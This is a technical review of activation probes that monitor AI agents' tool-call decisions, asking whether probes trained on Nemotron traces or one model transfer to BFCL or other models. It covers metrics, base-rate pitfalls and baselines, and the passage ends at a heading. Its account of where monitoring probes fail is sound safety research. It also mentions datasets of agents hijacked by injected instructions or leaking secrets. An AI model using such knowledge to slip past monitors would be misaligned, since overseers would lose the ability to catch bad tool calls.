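# Whether activation probes for tool-use decisions transfer across datasets and model families

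## What is a tool-use decision, and how does a probe read it?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and estimates something about what the model is doing or is about to do. In 2026 several research groups built such probes for AI agents, which are language models that can call outside tools such as a calculator, a search engine, or an email program. Some of these probes estimate whether the next step needs a tool, and others estimate whether the model will call one, whether the call contains a mistake, or how much damage it could do. An operator who has this estimate before the tool runs could block a bad call or prompt for a missing one. But each probe is trained on one model and one set of examples, and operators often replace their models and meet new kinds of request. A probe's practical value therefore depends on whether it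 still works when the data or the model changes.

### One step of an agent

An agent works in steps. At the start of each step, the model receives a text called the context, which contains general instructions, a description of each available tool (its name, what it does, and which arguments it takes), the conversation so far, and the results of any earlier tool calls. The model then writes either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text with a tool's name and its arguments. The software around the model detects the call, runs the tool, and adds the result to the context for the next step.

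Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) define tool use, also called function calling, as a model's ability to invoke external functions in response to a user's query. Their paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, presents the standard test of this skill.

A tool-use decision is an agent's choice between calling a tool and answering without it. The running example is the request "Compute exactly: (810 × 87) − 85 + 178" from When2Tool, a benchmark that Sun, Liu and colleagues built to study when agents need their tools (*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, 2026). The agent has a calculator tool named evaluate_expression. It can pass the expression to the calculator and report the result, 70,563, or it can do the arithmetic itself and answer directly, which risks a mistake.

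### Hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for that token's position, called the hidden state or activation. Its length depends on the model. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) worked with three models in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, with hidden states of 2,880 numbers (GPT-OSS 20B), 3,584 (a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model) and 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B).

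Each layer adds its contribution to the list and passes the sum on. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into scores for the next token. Every position can draw on the positions before it, so the hidden state at the last token of the prompt can hold information about the whole request and all the tool descriptions. The model computes that state before it writes the first word of its reply, so a probe could detect a decision early.

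The model whose hidden states a probe reads is the probe's backbone.

### The linear probe

Most of the probes in this literature are linear, a design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability.

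Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and a probe for "this step needs a tool" had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (1.5, 0.5), the total w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. For h = (0.2, 1.1), the total is 0.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1.2, and p ≈ 0.23. The operator picks a threshold to turn p into a yes or no. At 0.5, only the first step counts as needing a tool; at 0.9, neither does.

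To train the probe, researchers run the backbone over many examples, save the hidden states, label each one with a y of 0 or 1, and adjust w and b to minimize the average loss, where the loss for each example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. If the first step above needs a tool, its loss is 0.13. If it does not, its loss is 2.13, because confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The backbone does not change during training. Kramár and colleagues point out that running the finished probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes its hidden states anyway.

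A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, while the training sets in this field often hold fewer than a thousand examples. With more weights than examples, the probe can nearly always separate its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and test only on held-out examples. These precautions guard against memorisation, but the probe can still learn a quirk that the training and test examples share, which researchers can detect only by testing on different data.

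A successful probe also doesn't prove that the backbone uses the information the probe found. To test that, researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to the hidden state during generation to change what the model does. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states for a few requests that call for tool A, do the same for tool B, and add the scaled difference between the two averages, α(B − A), to push the model from A toward B.

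### Sparse autoencoders

The weights of a linear probe are hard to interpret because each number in a hidden state usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is called a feature and is meant to stand for something a person can recognise. The SAE computes z = φ(W·h + c), where W is a large table of learned weights, c is a list of offsets and φ is a function that leaves only a few entries active. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) train linear probes on z instead of h for two backbones, GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The features in their GPT-OSS SAEs are numbered past 106,000, and the probe for tool need keeps 200 of them. One of these is labelled "numbers and numerical data", and a Gemma feature in their probe for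 risk is labelled "usernames, passwords, authentication". A language model writes these labels by summarising the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they are guesses about the feature's meaning. Each backbone needs its own SAE, because an SAE fits only the model whose hidden states it was trained on.

### Six labels for one request

A probe learns whatever its labels record, and the arithmetic request can carry at least six different ones.

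Tatsat and Shater define need by the reference answer, so a step needs a tool if the correct next action in the dataset is a tool call. For example, if the reference transcript for the sum continues with a call to evaluate_expression, the label is "needed" for every model, however good it is at arithmetic.

Some papers label a tool as needed when the model fails without it. Sun and colleagues have the model answer once without tools and apply the label if the answer is wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, use a stricter test. They run the model ten times without tools and count a tool as needed if even one run fails. By this rule, a model that correctly answers 70,563 in nine of ten runs needs the calculator, though a single attempt would most likely have produced the label "not needed". A stronger model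 that is right all ten times does not need it. Transferring a probe to another model therefore changes the hidden states and can also change the label for the same request.

The *action taken* label records whether the model calls a tool once it has its tools back. If the nine-in-ten model does the sum without calling a tool, need is 1 and action is 0. Cheng and colleagues collect both labels for the same queries to study how the two relate inside the model.

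Besides the calculator, When2Tool offers a tool that returns the last result and one that clears it, so a model that decides to make a call must also choose which tool to use. Wu and colleagues predict the tool before the call and score the prediction against the tool the dataset names for the request, which may differ from the one the model goes on to name.

*The correctness of the call.* Healy and colleagues compare the tool's name and arguments with a reference call, so they count it as an error if the model calls evaluate_expression but drops the last term and sends (810 × 87) − 85. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sort outcomes into correct calls and six kinds of error: text that software cannot parse, an argument of the wrong data type, an invented tool or parameter name, a missing parameter, a plausible but wrong value (such as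 the expression with the dropped term), and a call where the task required none. They usually train their probe with all six kinds as one class. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, also count a missing call as an error, so a model that correctly answers 70,563 without using the calculator is still marked wrong if the reference contains a call.

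Tatsat and Shater assign each tool call a risk tier based on what the call could do, which they judge by keywords in the tool's name. Read-only lookups are low risk, limited writing or creating is medium, and logging in, sending messages or running dangerous commands is high. A calculator changes nothing outside the conversation, so the example falls in the low tier. If the agent did the same sum with a tool named python_exec, the call would be high risk, because that name is on the high-risk list.

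Two probes that both "predict tool use" can therefore give opposite outputs for this request and each be correct by its own labels. The papers' descriptions do not always make clear which labels a probe uses. Tatsat and Shater write that their monitor estimates whether the model is "internally preparing to delegate to a tool", which sounds like a prediction of the model's action, but the probe's labels come from the reference answer.

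### Where a probe reads

The token position at which a probe reads activations determines what it can detect. At the last token of the prompt, the model has written nothing, so a warning can still prompt a call that the model would have left out. Averaging over recent tokens, as Tatsat and Shater do with the last 32 before the action, gives a signal that depends less on any one word. At the end of a finished call, the name and arguments are already in the text, so a probe can detect a term the model has just dropped while there is still time to block the call. A probe at this position has nothing to read when the model makes no call.

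| Study | Label | Position and layers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsat and Shater | Need by reference answer; risk tier | Average of the last 32 tokens before the action; six layers (GPT-OSS) or four (Gemma) | Linear, on SAE features |
| Sun and colleagues | Need by the model's own failure | Last prompt token; all layers together | Linear |
| Cheng and colleagues | Need by failure in any of ten runs; action taken | Each of the last 20 query tokens at each layer, one probe apiece | Linear |
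| Wu and colleagues | Tool that the dataset names | Last prompt token; various layers | Closest average hidden state |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | Correctness, including missing calls | Last prompt token before the call; last layer | Linear |
| Yeats and colleagues | Correctness | Last token of the finished call; every fifth layer, one probe apiece | Linear |
| Healy and colleagues | Correctness | Tool name, arguments and closing token; last layer | Small neural network |

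### The datasets

Three datasets come up repeatedly.

- BFCL contains user requests with tool descriptions and reference calls, some of them single requests and some conversations of several turns.
- The Nemotron function-calling data, from NVIDIA, contains multi-step agent traces in which each row is one decision point with its correct next action.
- τ-bench contains multi-turn conversations in which an agent works with an airline's or a retailer's tools.

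Two results reported on BFCL may have no examples in common, because the benchmark includes different kinds of tasks. Yeats and colleagues use 750 of its single-turn requests, in Python, Java and JavaScript. Tatsat and Shater use multi-turn episodes, such as a trading session whose expected calls run from place_order through cancel_order to create_ticket.

### Three meanings of transfer

In dataset transfer, the backbone stays the same and the data changes. For example, researchers might train a probe on Nemotron traces and run it on BFCL with the same w and b. If they also keep the same threshold, the test is zero-shot.

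Recipe transfer means repeating the training procedure on another model, which produces a new probe with new weights. If the new probe works, the second model also holds a readable signal that the procedure can find. This still requires labelled examples from the second model, and success gives no reason to think that the first probe's weights would work there.

A carried probe keeps the first model's weights, but they cannot be applied directly to the second model, because a list of 2,880 weights does not fit a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Equal length would not be enough either, because separately trained models arrange their information differently. Suppose a second model stores the two numbers from the earlier example in the opposite order. The step that was (1.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1.5), so the total drops from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. The probe gets the step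 wrong even though all the information is still there. A carried probe therefore needs a map between the two sets of hidden states, which in this case would swap the numbers back.

To move a probe from one model to another, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, run both models on the same few hundred anchor examples. They then describe each new input by the angular distance between its hidden states and those of each anchor. This gives one number per anchor in any model, so a probe trained on one model's distances can run unchanged on another's. They test trivia, safety monitoring and mathematics, but not tool use. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moves probes between two more closely related models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter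 one.

Published claims often fail to distinguish these meanings. Tatsat and Shater trained separate probes for GPT-OSS and Gemma, on different SAEs and different layers. Their conclusion that "the same monitoring recipe transfers across backbones" therefore describes recipe transfer, not a single probe that works on both models. Their move from Nemotron to BFCL is dataset transfer within each backbone. Bakker and Louizos separately test a new dataset on the same model, a new model on the same dataset, and both changes at once.

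## How is transfer measured, and when does high agreement mislead?

Claims about transfer often rest on agreement alone (also called accuracy), which is the share of steps on which the probe's output matches the reference label. Agreement can be high even for a classifier that has learned nothing, because one class often makes up most of a dataset.

### Two classifiers with the same agreement

Suppose a new dataset has 1,000 steps and 880 of them need a tool, a base rate of 88%. A rule that always outputs "tool" agrees with the labels on 88% of steps. A probe that outputs "tool" on 774 of the 880 steps that need one, and "no tool" on 106 of the 120 that don't, also agrees on 880 steps. Agreement alone therefore can't distinguish this fairly good probe from the useless rule.

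Most of the other metrics start from the same four counts. The probe has 774 true positives (TP), 106 misses (FN), 106 true negatives (TN) and 14 false alarms (FP). The rule has 880 true positives, 120 false alarms, and no misses or true negatives. N is the number of steps.

| Metric | Formula | Depends on threshold? | Depends on base rate? | Rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (TP + TN)/N | Yes | Yes | 88% | 88% |
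| Balanced accuracy | ½[TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)] | Yes | No | 50% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | Average of 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN) | Yes | Yes | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance) | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.57 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | Yes | Yes | 0 (by convention) | 0.61 |
| AUROC | P(score of a random positive > score of a random negative) | No | No | 0.5 | Needs the scores |
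| Precision-recall area ÷ base rate | (∫ precision d(recall))/base rate | No | Yes | 1 | Needs the scores |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. The probe classifies 88.0% of the tool steps and 88.3% of the other steps correctly, while the rule gets 100% and 0%. Macro-F1 averages a score for each class that is high only if the classifier finds most of that class and is usually right when it predicts that class.

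Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance if outputs and labels were unrelated but kept their frequencies. The probe outputs "tool" on 788 steps, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.788 + 0.12 × 0.212 = 0.719, and kappa is (0.880 − 0.719)/(1 − 0.719) = 0.57. The rule's chance agreement is 0.88, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between labels and outputs when both are written as 0 or 1. The probe's correlation is 80,560/132,820 = 0.61. Cheng and colleagues report this measure because their classes are uneven in size, and they treat 0.5 or more as good to strong.

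AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate, because it always compares one positive with one negative. The area under the precision-recall curve also covers all thresholds, averaging precision (the share of the probe's positive outputs that are right) over every level of recall (the share of positives it finds). Guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, so Yeats and colleagues divide the area by the base rate to give guessing a score of 1. The highest possible score still depends on the base rate. A perfect probe scores 10 if 10% of calls are faulty, but only 2.5 if 40% are.

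Even kappa and the Matthews correlation are hard to compare across datasets. If the probe above were tested on 500 steps of each kind and its success rate within each class did not change, its agreement would stay at 88%, but both metrics would rise to 0.76. A fall in kappa on a new benchmark can therefore come from the benchmark's base rate alone.

The risk probe that Tatsat and Shater trained on GPT-OSS 20B reached 90.3% accuracy on held-out Nemotron steps, but 876 of those 987 steps are low risk, so always answering "low" would score 88.8%. The probe does find 49 of the 69 high-risk steps, all of which would be missed by always answering "low". Its macro-F1 over the three risk tiers is 0.70 according to the paper's confusion matrix and appendix, although the main results table gives 0.64. For transfer to BFCL, the paper reports the tool-need probe's agreement (87.7% for GPT-OSS) without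 a balanced metric.

### Ranking and calibration

A probe can put new steps in the right order and still classify many of them wrongly. Suppose a new dataset formats its prompts differently, which adds 2 to the total w·h + b for every step. The total for a step that needs no tool might then rise from −1 (a probability of 0.27) to +1 (0.73), which crosses the 0.5 threshold and causes a false alarm. AUROC doesn't change, because the steps are still in the same order. Lowering b by 2 would undo the shift, but finding that correction usually takes some labelled examples from the new dataset.

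Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, measured ranking and thresholds separately. They built probes for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains, with Llama 3.2 1B as the backbone, and applied each domain's probe to every other domain. The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Thresholds transferred less well. When a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate was applied to a new domain, the median false-alarm rate was 7% and the 95th percentile was 26–31%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and true frequencies, also rose from 0.023 to 0.156.

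*Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, explains why zero-shot tests keep the original threshold. Choosing a new one for each dataset would test a calibration step along with the probe. AUROC is still worth reporting beside the fixed-threshold result because it indicates whether a new threshold could help.

Choosing a new threshold doesn't always fix a probe that transfers poorly. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.701–0.860 on 70 pairs that each matched a harmful request with a harmless twin. At their old thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless twins. Thresholds chosen on labelled pairs still left an error of 0.23–0.33, because the probes were worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones on these pairs.

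### Need, probe output and action

The metrics so far compare the probe's output with a label. Tatsat and Shater also record the agent's action, so each step has three entries: whether the task required a tool, whether the probe indicated that one was needed, and whether the agent called one. Comparing the first and third entries shows the agent's errors, which are missed calls and unnecessary calls.

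During real use, the operator has no reference answer and sees only the tool-need probe's output and the agent's action. The probe can therefore help the operator spot an error only when the two disagree, which happens in four ways.

| Tool needed? | Probe output | Agent's action | What the warning means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tool | No call | The probe caught a missed call |
| No | No tool | Call | The probe caught an unnecessary call |
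| No | Tool | No call | False warning about a correct answer |
| Yes | No tool | Call | False warning about a correct call |

A warning appears only when the probe and the agent disagree, so mistakes they share produce no warning. A probe's usefulness therefore depends on the agent's behavior as well as the probe's accuracy. If the agent calls a tool at every step, the invented probe disagrees with it on the 212 steps where the probe outputs "no tool", but only 106 of those calls are unnecessary. Blocking all 212 would also stop 106 needed calls. If the agent never calls a tool, the same probe warns on 788 steps and is right on 774 of them, or 98%.

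### Five test designs, from weakest to strongest

Randomly splitting steps is the least informative test of transfer. Neighbouring steps in an agent's trace share most of their context, so a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. *Tri-Info* (2026), which predicts failures of robot-control models, avoids this by assigning each whole trajectory to one set before cutting it into windows.

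Splitting by trajectory removes the near-duplicates but can leave the same tasks on both sides of the split. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a dataset of 12,536 agent trajectories, some hijacked by injected instructions. Every task template occurs in its training, validation and test sets, so a detector could score well by recognising the task. *DriftNet* (2026) splits the same trajectories so that no template appears in more than one set.

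Held-out environments are a harder test because the tools and the kind of problem are also new. In the main When2Tool test by Sun and colleagues, the 2,250 test tasks are new but come from the same 15 environments as the 900 training tasks. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a held-out test. Its probes classify requests by whether they require outside information, computation, or a change to an outside system. It reserves five of 25 domains for testing and draws another 200 test requests mainly from benchmarks not used for training.

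Researchers can also hold out types of label, as Yeats and colleagues do when they train a probe on some kinds of tool-call error and test it on others. Success suggests that the probe has learned something the errors have in common. But the requests all come from one benchmark, so the probe may depend on that benchmark's format.

The strongest design is a zero-shot test on another benchmark, which changes the requests, the tools, the prompt format and usually the base rate at once. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used linear probes for malicious prompts, trained and tested on 18 datasets, to measure how far an ordinary split can overstate performance on unseen datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and test data, and 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

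Most of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could score well just by recognising the source dataset. A separate classifier using SAE features identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The gap remained when he looked only at datasets with both kinds of prompt, so single-class datasets don't fully explain it.

A zero-shot failure doesn't reveal which of the many changes caused it. The narrower designs remain useful for finding that out.

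### What to compare a probe with

The majority-class rule is the minimum baseline. A stronger baseline is a classifier that uses only the text, usually a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight. If it performs as well as the probe, the hidden states may have added nothing.

Choo and colleagues compared probes on four models with text-only classifiers. On the main test, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of requests, against 83.3–86.0% for the text classifiers. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. On these, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text classifiers to 36–39%. The hidden states therefore held information that the text classifiers missed, but the probes' drop of at least 30 points suggests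 that they also relied partly on wording.

To support a claim that a probe transfers, the text classifier it is compared with also has to be tested on datasets it wasn't trained on. Sadhu and colleagues tested both this way, holding out each of 11 datasets in turn. The probe and the text classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728 on the held-out datasets, but their scores on individual datasets differed. On one compliance dataset the probe scored 0.783 and the text classifier 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the text classifier 0.865.

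A text classifier also has an advantage when the operator replaces the backbone model. It doesn't use the model's hidden states, so it keeps working unchanged. This is why Choo and colleagues' text baselines have identical scores for all four models. The advantage shrinks if the label depends on the model, for example when a query is labeled as needing a tool because the model failed to answer it without one.

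A probe must be compared with a strong baseline. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether an agent's next call will leak a secret. A text classifier given only the latest message performed nearly as well as the probe, and most of the probe's lead over an untrained monitor came from training on the labels. A baseline's performance also depends on how many labels it is trained on. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000.

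In some datasets, features that have little to do with the question predict the labels. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six surface features to recover the labels of HaluEval QA, a benchmark for made-up answers, with an AUROC of 0.973.

Shuffling the labels tests for a different problem, information leaking from the test set. Researchers assign the training labels at random and repeat the procedure. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, and if it stays higher, information is leaking. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports this control for a probe that identifies ten emotions. Guessing gives 10.0% accuracy, shuffled labels 10.6%, TF-IDF (a baseline that uses only word counts) 54.6% and the probe 63.6%. The control shows no sign of leakage, but word counts alone achieve 44.6 of the probe's 53.6 points above guessing.

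A probe can reach perfect accuracy and pass a shuffling test without showing what it has learned. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, and it was 100% accurate. Each kind came from a single benchmark, so the probe may have detected the benchmark instead. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the benchmark's identity and other format features from the hidden states. They took this as proof that format explained everything, but the benchmark's identity coincided exactly with the reasoning label, so removing one also removed the other. Their data therefore can't show whether the probe had learned to detect the benchmark or the kind of reasoning.

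The control should also repeat any search for the best layer. When Sadhu and colleagues chose the best layer for randomly drawn directions, the AUROC averaged 0.714 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that picking the best of ten classifiers by their test scores inflated AUROC by 0.04 on average. Cheng and colleagues train several hundred probes per model, so the best score among them needs this kind of check.

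The model's output probabilities provide another baseline that takes little compute. Yeats and colleagues use perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each of the T tokens in its call. A high value means low confidence in the generated tokens. For a probe that predicts whether the model will call a tool, a natural equivalent is the probability of the token that opens a call. A probe may not clearly outperform such baselines. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems had an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.727 for a classifier based on the spread of the output probabilities. With 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141.

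Finally, training a probe on the new dataset shows how much signal a transferred probe could have found. On the legal questions, Sadhu and colleagues' transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.549, while a probe trained on that dataset reached 0.777. The hidden states therefore held a usable signal, and the transferred probe missed most of it. If both probes had failed, better transfer methods would have had little to recover.

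### Retained signal

Raw AUROCs make losses look small, because guessing already scores 0.5. A fairer summary is the retained signal, the share of the probe's advantage over guessing that survives the move:

retained signal = (transfer AUROC − 0.5)/(in-domain AUROC − 0.5)

A probe that falls from 0.90 to 0.70 keeps half of its margin over chance (0.20 of 0.40). Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B keeps 83%, and those in *The Entanglement Wall* keep between about 40% and 72%. A negative value means the probe ranks new cases worse than guessing.

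The in-domain AUROC normally comes from held-out examples of the training dataset, so if the new dataset is harder, the ratio falls even when the probe transfers as well as any probe could. Using the AUROC of a probe trained on the new data as the denominator avoids this. Measured this way, Sadhu and colleagues' probe keeps 18% of the available signal on the legal questions and 65% on average over the 11 datasets.

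Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, computes a similar ratio from accuracy, counting only the margin over the majority class. His probes predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. When transferred between three question sets, the probes kept 81% of that margin on Llama 3.2 3B, −14% on Qwen3 1.7B and −54% on Gemma 2 2B. Because accuracy depends on the threshold, the negative values could come from misplaced thresholds as well as from a reduced ability to rank questions. The Qwen figure is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy because that probe had little margin to begin with.

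The AUROC version has the opposite weakness, because it ignores thresholds. When Sadhu and colleagues tested probes across regulatory domains, the probes retained 98% of their signal, but in the worst cases their false-alarm rate was more than five times the target rate.

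## Does a probe trained on Nemotron agent traces work on BFCL?

Tatsat and Shater ran the most direct test of dataset transfer for tool-use probes. They trained probes for tool need and tool risk on Nemotron traces, then applied them zero-shot to multi-turn BFCL conversations. On GPT-OSS 20B, the need probe agreed with BFCL's reference answers on 87.7% of steps, compared with 75.3% on held-out Nemotron steps. But about 88% of the BFCL steps need a tool, so a rule that always outputs "tool" would score about the same. The published figures therefore don't show whether the probe transfers very well or can no longer distinguish steps that need a tool from steps that don't. The risk probes matched the reference tier on only about half of the steps.

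### The probes and their labels

For each step, Tatsat and Shater average the hidden states over the last 32 tokens at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of GPT-OSS and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of Gemma 3 27B. They concatenate the SAE features from all these layers and keep the ones that best separate the classes. From these features, the need probe outputs a single probability, and the risk probe outputs one probability for each of three tiers, which add up to 1.

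The need probes for GPT-OSS and Gemma are trained slightly differently. The GPT-OSS probe keeps 200 features and uses the lasso, a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The Gemma probe keeps 2,000 features and uses an elastic net, which tends to share weight among features that rise and fall together. The risk probes for both models keep 1,000 features and use an elastic net.

The keyword scheme for risk puts 920 of the 968 distinct tools in the Nemotron data in the low tier, 27 in the medium tier and 21 in the high tier. Small differences in naming can change a tool's tier. For example, run-code counts as medium and python_exec counts as high, although both run code.

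The paper's tables label the Nemotron rows "pivot steps". NVIDIA's *PivotRL* (2026) uses "pivot" to mean a turn selected for training an agent. A reference model tries each turn several times, and the method keeps the turns where some attempts succeed, some fail, and the average success rate is low. On two agent benchmarks, 71% of randomly chosen turns had attempts that all succeeded or all failed, so this filter removes most ordinary turns. Tatsat and Shater don't say whether NVIDIA filtered the Nemotron rows this way. If it did, the Nemotron test consists of unusually hard decisions, and a probe could score higher on BFCL because the steps there are easier.

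### Results on held-out Nemotron steps

The need probe clearly works on Nemotron. The GPT-OSS test set has 1,027 steps that need a tool and 966 that don't, so a constant answer would be right about half the time. The GPT-OSS probe is right on 75.3% of steps, including 74.0% of those that need a tool and 76.7% of those that don't. Gemma's probe is right on 71.4% of steps, including 74.5% of those that need a tool and 68.2% of those that don't.

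In a revised version of the paper, Tatsat and Shater add probes trained directly on the averaged hidden states, without an SAE. These raw probes beat the SAE probes on every Nemotron measure.

| Held-out Nemotron | GPT-OSS, SAE | GPT-OSS, raw | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need accuracy | 75.3% | 81.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk accuracy | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.1% | 86.7% | Not published |
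| Risk macro-F1 | 0.699 | 0.799 | 0.668 | 0.855 |

The SAE risk probes are less than two points more accurate than always answering "low", but they are more useful than that gap suggests. Always answering "low" would give a macro-F1 of only about 0.31. Gemma's SAE probe finds 61 of 89 high-risk steps, and 61 of the 91 steps it rates high are correct. It finds only 21 of 45 medium-risk steps. As with GPT-OSS, the paper's main results table lists a lower macro-F1 for this probe (0.62) than the confusion matrix and the appendix do (0.668).

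The raw and SAE probes were tested on different data. For GPT-OSS, the raw risk test has 964 rows with 83 in the high tier, while the SAE test has 987 rows with 69. The smaller test has more high-risk steps, so the rows or their labels must differ. The 6.5-point advantage on need is probably still real, because that is a large gap for tests of nearly 2,000 steps.

One published trace suggests what the need probe responds to. In a 16-step conversation about company finances, the GPT-OSS probe outputs a probability of 0.881 when the user asks for Tesla's income statement and 0.202 at the next step of the same request. For Johnson & Johnson's earnings schedule, the probability falls from 0.632 to 0.163 to 0.040 over three steps. Tatsat and Shater interpret this as the signal rising when the agent needs fresh information and falling once it has it.

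A simpler cue could produce the same pattern. The context ends with the user's request before the first call and with a tool's output afterwards, and a probe that averages over the last 32 tokens could learn to tell the two apart. In a second trace, about regular Bitcoin purchases, the agent keeps working on the same request for several steps, and the probe is much less decisive, with 10 of its 16 probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7. Two traces can't establish which explanation is right. A text-only classifier trained on the same 32 tokens could help, but the paper doesn't include one.

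Four of the five leading need features in GPT-OSS have labels about numbers, mathematics or measurements, and the fifth has a label about legal and formal language. The labels for Gemma's leading need features include punctuation and common words. A probe built on such features might detect the subject or format of a request, which could easily change with the dataset, instead of the need for a tool.

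Tatsat and Shater also set some of the leading features to zero and reran the need probe on ten held-out steps per model. In GPT-OSS, removing the top 10 features reversed 4 of the 10 decisions and moved the probability by 0.431 on average. In Gemma, removing the top 200 reversed only one decision and moved the probability by 0.146. Removing random features had almost no effect. They conclude that the signal is concentrated in GPT-OSS and spread out in Gemma.

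That difference may come from the probes rather than the models. The lasso concentrates weight on a few features, while the elastic net spreads it, and Gemma's probe had ten times as many features to spread it over. The ablation changes only the probe's input, so it identifies the features the probe depends on. It does not test whether the backbone uses those features to decide on a call, or whether they mean the same thing on BFCL.

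### The base rate on BFCL

Tatsat and Shater run the probes on BFCL by converting each conversation into steps like those in Nemotron, using the transcript up to each step as the context. They don't report how many steps need a tool, but their figures for the agents' behavior are enough to calculate it.

GPT-OSS's actions matched the reference on 83.6% of steps. It failed to call a tool on 10.8% of the steps that needed one, and it made a call on 56.3% of the steps that didn't. If p is the share of steps that need a tool, then

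0.836 = 0.892p + 0.437(1 − p), so p = 0.399/0.455 ≈ 0.877.

Gemma matched the reference on 87.6% of steps, with 0.2% missed calls and 98.5% unnecessary ones:

0.876 = 0.998p + 0.015(1 − p), so p = 0.861/0.983 ≈ 0.876.

Always outputting "tool" would agree with the reference on about 87.7% of steps. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it depends on all the rates covering the same rows. The close match between the two models supports that assumption.

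A separate count of BFCL's contents gives almost the same number. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined BFCL's four multi-turn categories, which share 200 conversations. In the base category, only 3 of 734 user turns should produce no tool call. Two other categories each add one turn per conversation in which a required function or parameter is missing, so 203 of the 934 turns in each should produce no call. If the fourth category, which has longer contexts, has the same turns as the base category, 2,924 of the 3,336 turns across all four categories (87.65%) need a tool.

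The match also suggests that each BFCL step in the probe test is a whole user turn. Counting individual reference calls instead would put the base rate near 92%.

Gemma's episode results support the same conclusion. An agent that calls a tool at every turn would pass nearly all the conversations in two categories and none in the two with missing information, for a success rate of about 50%, and Gemma's rate is 50.0%. Nearly all its errors are calls on turns that expect none, so the average position of its first failure, 1.17 turns, depends mostly on where BFCL places those turns. Gemma's early failures may therefore reflect the benchmark's design more than the short window for operator intervention that Tatsat and Shater infer from them.

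### What 87.7% agreement allows

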